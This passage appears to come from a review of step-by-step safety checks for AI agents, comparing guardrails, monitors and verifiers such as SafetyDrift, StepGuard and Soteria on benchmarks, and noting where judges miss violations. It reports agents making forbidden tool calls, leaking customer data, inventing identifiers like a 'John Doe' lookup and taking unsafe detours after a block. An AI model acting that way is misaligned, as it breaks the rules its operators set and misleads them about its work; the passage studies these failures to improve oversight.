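The sensors in the detailed runs were wrong about 0.7% of the time. In the simplified trials, AKR took no hazardous action at error rates up to 2%, and hazards appeared in 0.2% of trials at a 5% error rate and 0.4% at 10%. A sensor error does harm only if it wrongly confirms a precondition of an irreversible action. The trials drew each error independently, whereas low sunlight at the pole could cause a camera to make many errors in a row.

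The label "reversible" can be wrong too. Huang and colleagues class an action by what it does when it works, so picking up and placing an item both count as reversible. In five of the 58 runs, a supposedly reversible action led to a dead end because the robot dropped an item and had no skill for lifting it off the ground. The study doesn't count these drops as hazardous, because it uses that word only for irreversible actions with a false precondition.

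Meeting the preconditions for each action also doesn't guarantee a good plan. Handing over cargo, which is irreversible, requires the right item and an empty destination. A robot could meet both conditions and still deliver its only spare filter to one station just before another station needed it more.

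## Step-by-step checks on language-model agents

The lunar robot's check relied on engineers listing the preconditions of every action in advance. An assistant that answers customers or manages files has too many possible actions for a complete list, so developers often have a second language model judge each action before it happens. A task can still go wrong if the second model lacks information or misjudges the information it has. Even when it is right to block an action, the agent may be unable to finish the task.

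### What a guardrail receives

A *guardrail* is a local check on an agent's *tool calls*, such as a request to an email program. *ToolSafe* (2026) writes the verdict as

$$y_t = f(a_t,\ H_t,\ u,\ T)$$

where *a*ₜ is the proposed call, *H*ₜ the earlier calls and their results, *u* the user's request and *T* the descriptions of the tools.

*OSGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The guardrail receives only the request, the current screen and the proposed action. It can recognise a click that would delete a folder, but the screen may not show whether the agent has made a backup. When the guardrail blocks an action, it gives a reason, and the agent proposes another action from the same screen.

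Other guardrails replace the judge with exact rules and a record of past actions. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) keeps a journal of the agent's calls and checks each new call against rules such as "look up the order before changing it". Text inside a tool's output never counts as evidence that a rule is met.

The results give a rough idea of how often a check needs to know what the agent did earlier. In simulated customer-service tasks, the guardrail stopped 1,702 calls by five models. About a quarter (411) were valid in the current state but lacked a required earlier step, such as identifying the customer. The stopped calls also included 338 changes that the customer hadn't confirmed, which may overlap with the 411. Many of the others used the wrong tool or concerned someone else's account, which a check can detect without that history.

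### Predicting a leak from what the agent has done

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, study leaks made up of ordinary steps. In one example, an assistant has to summarise customer feedback for a team. It reads customer emails, saves its notes and sends the summary, which contains raw customer data. Their monitor, SafetyDrift, tracks three quantities during a run:

- the most sensitive data the agent has read, on a five-level scale from none to credentials
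- the most powerful kind of tool it has used, on a four-level scale from reading to network access
- whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all

This gives 60 possible states, which twelve rules sort into five risk levels from "safe" to "violated". Reading sensitive data counts as a mild risk. If the agent has also used the network and done something irreversible, the run counts as a violation.

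Dhodapkar and Pishori used recorded runs to estimate how often agents move between these levels. The monitor looks up the resulting probability of a violation within the next few steps and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold. It uses separate estimates for communication, data handling, system administration and debugging.

The recordings came from Claude Sonnet, which worked on 40 simulated tasks several times each, producing 357 traces. The researchers fitted the model to 285 traces and tested it on the other 72, of which 38 contained a violation.

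| Monitor | Violating runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules for risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language-model judge without memory | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| The same judge with the three most recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift raised the alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Showing the judge three recent actions as well hardly improved its detection and caused more false alarms, so some history was not enough by itself.

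Most of SafetyDrift's advantage could come from knowing the kind of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, compared with only 6 of the 157 technical runs. An operator who flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent took any action would catch 180 of the 186 runs with violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). These rates are about the same as SafetyDrift's on the test traces.

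The labels also favour SafetyDrift. Rules about tools and files decided 85% of them, and these rules can't detect whether the agent removed the customer data before sending its email. If it did, the run still counts as a violation, and a judge that read the email and correctly approved it would be marked as having missed a violation.

The rules also don't track the order of events, because the first two quantities record only the highest level reached. Suppose an agent sends a public newsletter, then reads a customer file, then permanently deletes a draft. This violates the rules as written, even though no customer data left the company.

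Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. This follows from their model, in which risk levels never go down, each level has some estimated chance of leading to a higher one, and there is no state for a finished task. An agent at the "critical" level, for example, has a 7% chance of a violation at each step, so over 50 steps the chance is 97%. Real runs lasted 8.3 steps on average, and Dhodapkar and Pishori say the relevant figure is the risk within the expected length of the task.

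### A budget for the worst outcomes

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, carry a budget from one step to the next. Before each action, their system samples several possible outcomes and gives each a cost. The cost combines fixed rules, such as whether the call would send personal data to an outside address, with a score from a language model. The system then takes a weighted average of the worst outcomes, *M*ₜ, and allows the action if

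$$M_t\ \le\ B-C_t$$

where *B* is the budget for the whole task and *C*ₜ is the cost so far. Otherwise the agent has to try something else. After a few failed attempts, the system gives a safe standard reply and ends the task.

On the Agent Security Bench, averaged over four models, the method cut the success rate of attacks in the user's prompt from 76.9% to 45.2%. For attacks hidden in material the agent reads, it cut the rate from 48.6% to 29.7%. The task completion rate without attacks stayed about the same, at 63.6% compared with 61.8%. On AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 fell from 6.8% to 1.4%, again with little effect on ordinary tasks.

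Without the budget limit, attacks in the prompt succeeded 87.75% of the time with Llama 3 70B, the same rate as with no defence. This doesn't show that sharing a budget across steps is better than setting a separate limit for each step, because the version without the shared budget apparently had no limit at all.

The check also doesn't keep the tail risk of the whole task within the budget, because it subtracts only costs that have occurred. Suppose the budget is 20, and each action has a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 50 and otherwise costs nothing. If *M*ₜ is a plain average over the worst 5% of outcomes, it equals 10, so the action passes. Until a disaster happens, the budget stays at 20 and every action passes. Over 100 actions, the chance of a disaster is 63%, and the average cost in the worst 5% of runs is 50. The risk budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by subtracting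 each risk when the agent takes it, even if nothing goes wrong.

Sampling can also miss rare disasters. If the system draws ten outcomes, a 1% disaster will appear in only about one check in ten.

### Judges that make mistakes

A judge that receives the whole history can still misread it. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge tool calls from the request, the tool descriptions, the history and the proposed call. They generated training examples in groups that begin identically and diverge at one risky step. In one version the agent takes the unsafe action, in another it refuses, and in a third it notices the danger and continues more safely. Each group also includes a harmless task that uses the same tools, so that the model doesn't learn that the tools themselves are dangerous.

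After this first stage, the model recognised 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones. A second stage gave more weight to whichever kind it was judging less accurately, which changed these figures to 86.4% and 78.4%. Other guardrails were much more one-sided. AgentDoG, which builds on a similar 4-billion-parameter model, recognised 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones. The general-purpose model that StepGuard started from recognised 22.2% of unsafe examples and 98.9% of safe ones.

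When StepGuard supervised a larger agent on AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, it cut the average attack success rate by 77.3%, to about 5%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks dropped from 70.9% to 52.8%. StepGuard had the history in all these tests, so its remaining errors are mainly of judgement.

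Newer models make such errors too. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had the rules in its instructions and still made forbidden calls in 14.8% of the episodes designed to provoke them. A specially trained guardrail reduced this to 8.2%.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes LlamaFirewall, a guardrail system that Meta uses in production. The system detects manipulative prompts, checks the agent's written reasoning for signs that the agent has strayed from its goal, and scans generated code for security flaws. It reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo by 90%, to 1.75%.

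#### Robots that overlook a danger

A model can also miss a danger it could recognize without knowing any earlier steps. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* gives a language model a formal description of a situation, a goal and the available actions. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife, and the description includes a child near the table. The robot can reach the goal by leaving the knife on the table or putting it in a drawer. The model isn't told which actions are dangerous, and a program checks its plan afterwards.

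Each danger in the benchmark depends only on the current state and the action. A check that included the danger conditions could therefore stop every dangerous plan by testing one action at a time. The safe plan typically needs only one extra action.

The benchmark contains 12,279 tasks, and the main comparison, run in late 2025, tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder ones. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Across 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they worked, ranged only from 38% to 57%. For three proprietary reasoning models, the share that avoided danger was 71% to 81%.

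Violations of privacy and social norms were harder for the models to avoid than physical dangers. With up to 64 useless actions added to the list of options, GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its rate of safe plans fell by 22.9 percentage points.

These are failures to recognise the danger, and a longer log would not correct them. If the same model were the judge, it might well approve the knife on the table.

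### Doing no harm and finishing the task

Sankar and colleagues also tested their guardrail against attacks from DTap, another benchmark, with agents that were allowed to read data but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, the completion rate stayed at 75%.

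In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) count an episode as a *safe success* only if the agent finishes the task without breaking a rule along the way. They ran 2,970 episodes on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated airline and shop customers, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the strictest setup, a verifier checked each proposed action against the company's rules. The same model served as agent and verifier. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of guarded episodes.

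The verifiers intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. The table compares the agents' results without a verifier and with the strictest one.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
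| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, so blocking can't be the main cause of the low rate. The "tax" the experiment does show is extra computation, since the guarded agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process).

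Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe success to agents looking for another unsafe route after an action is blocked. But the unguarded agents took such routes too. In one case, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The system accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

The 94.1% also can't cover all the violations the researchers counted afterwards. With GPT-OSS-20B, they found made-up or untraceable identifiers in 93.7% of retail episodes, but the verifiers rejected something in at most half of the guarded episodes. The judge must therefore have missed many of these violations, which a program that traced each identifier to its source, as Sah and colleagues propose, could have caught.

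They also conclude that agents rarely recover after a rejection, but the agents usually failed even without one. Episodes with a rejection and no technical error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. Recovery looks worse if the task must also be completed safely, and the rate in retail is then zero, but that figure includes violations the verifiers missed.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as "Very Low" because nobody has replicated the exact figures. Model size does not fully explain the figures either. On τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, a model with only 0.8 billion parameters completed 41.4% of tasks with Sankar and colleagues' guardrail, all without breaking any of the formalised rules. Much of the gap between this and a rate below 5% probably comes from differences in what each study counts as a violation. *When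 Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which compares ways of scoring agents on τ²-bench, found that checks just before actions took effect made no significant difference.

### Stronger models, and what happens after a block

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested four more capable models on τ²-bench. The table shows the share of tasks completed without a violation, first for airline and then retail.

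| Model | No guardrail | Language-model judge for each action | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0%, 20.2% | 40.0%, 18.4% | 60.0%, 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0%, 34.2% | 32.0%, 28.1% | 62.0%, 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0%, 31.6% | 24.0%, 23.7% | 70.0%, 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0%, 46.5% | 54.0%, 38.6% | 88.0%, 90.4% |

Safe success was far above 5% for all four models, even with no guardrail. But judging each action separately lowered safe success for every model in the retail tasks. The judge was again part of the problem. With Claude Opus 4.6, the airline tasks had 11 violations both with and without the judge.

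Soteria makes the agent write a plan before it acts. The plan is a kind of flowchart in which each branch depends on the results of earlier calls, and a theorem prover checks whether any path through it could break a rule or get stuck. If so, the agent revises the plan. For example, the prover rejects a cancellation plan that never checks whether the customer has already taken one of the flights. During the task, a monitor checks each call against the full history and blocks violations. After a block, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan to find another way to proceed.

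He and colleagues added these parts one at a time for two models in the airline tasks. With an unverified plan, safe success was 44% for GPT-5.4-mini and 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. Verifying the plan raised GPT-5.4-mini to 46% and left Gemini 3 Flash at 32%. Adding reusable verified sub-plans raised the rates to 50% and 38%, and adding the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. So blocking individual actions helped a lot when the agent had a plan to return to.

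The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recovery, though. If violations are ignored, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64.0% of airline tasks with no guardrail and 88.0% with Soteria, so the plan must also have helped with ordinary parts of the task. Soteria also raised the cost per airline task from $0.32 to $0.80.

Soteria's zero violations follow from its design, because the monitor enforces the same rules the researchers used for scoring. They wrote these rules with the help of a language model, validated them by hand, and corrected some while auditing the results. On a third benchmark, with long tasks involving files and documents, Soteria raised Opus's safe success only from 11.6% to 18.6%.

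#### Whether agents recover

Sankar and colleagues used a guardrail that applies its rules exactly, which let them measure how well agents recover from blocked calls separately from judge error. The five models they tested, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, completed 72.7% of τ²-bench tasks with no guardrail and 68.9% when the guardrail blocked calls without explanation. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the rate with no guardrail.

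Agents seldom met the missing requirement and then repeated a blocked action successfully. They did so in 5.5% of cases when the block came without an explanation and 9.1% when it came with one. But the task completion rate fell by only a few points, so most of the blocked actions can't have been essential to tasks the agent would otherwise have finished. The share of blocked actions that later succeed therefore understates how well agents recover.

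Some blocked calls need only a small correction, such as switching a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such corrections and proves that the corrected call complies with the rules. It found a correction for 88 of the 252 calls blocked because of a wrong value. They ran the search on recorded episodes, so they don't yet know how much it would help an agent during a task.

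Blocking can even help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes simple programs that check a call's details against the database before the call runs. In some tasks, a wrong change would corrupt the data and the agent couldn't repair it, so blocking such changes raised the completion rate.

Agents can also recover unsafely from a failed step. In an example from *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), an agent has to scan a file and verify an authorisation before uploading the file, but the scanner is unavailable. The agent could find another scanner or upload the file without an equivalent check, and either would complete the user's request. A guardrail that judges only the upload can't distinguish between the two because it lacks the history showing whether the file was checked.

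One of He and colleagues' rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. No guardrail can force this by blocking actions, but Soteria checks in advance that every path to the end of the plan includes this step, and checks again when the agent says it has finished. If the agent stops halfway, the file may still go unchecked.
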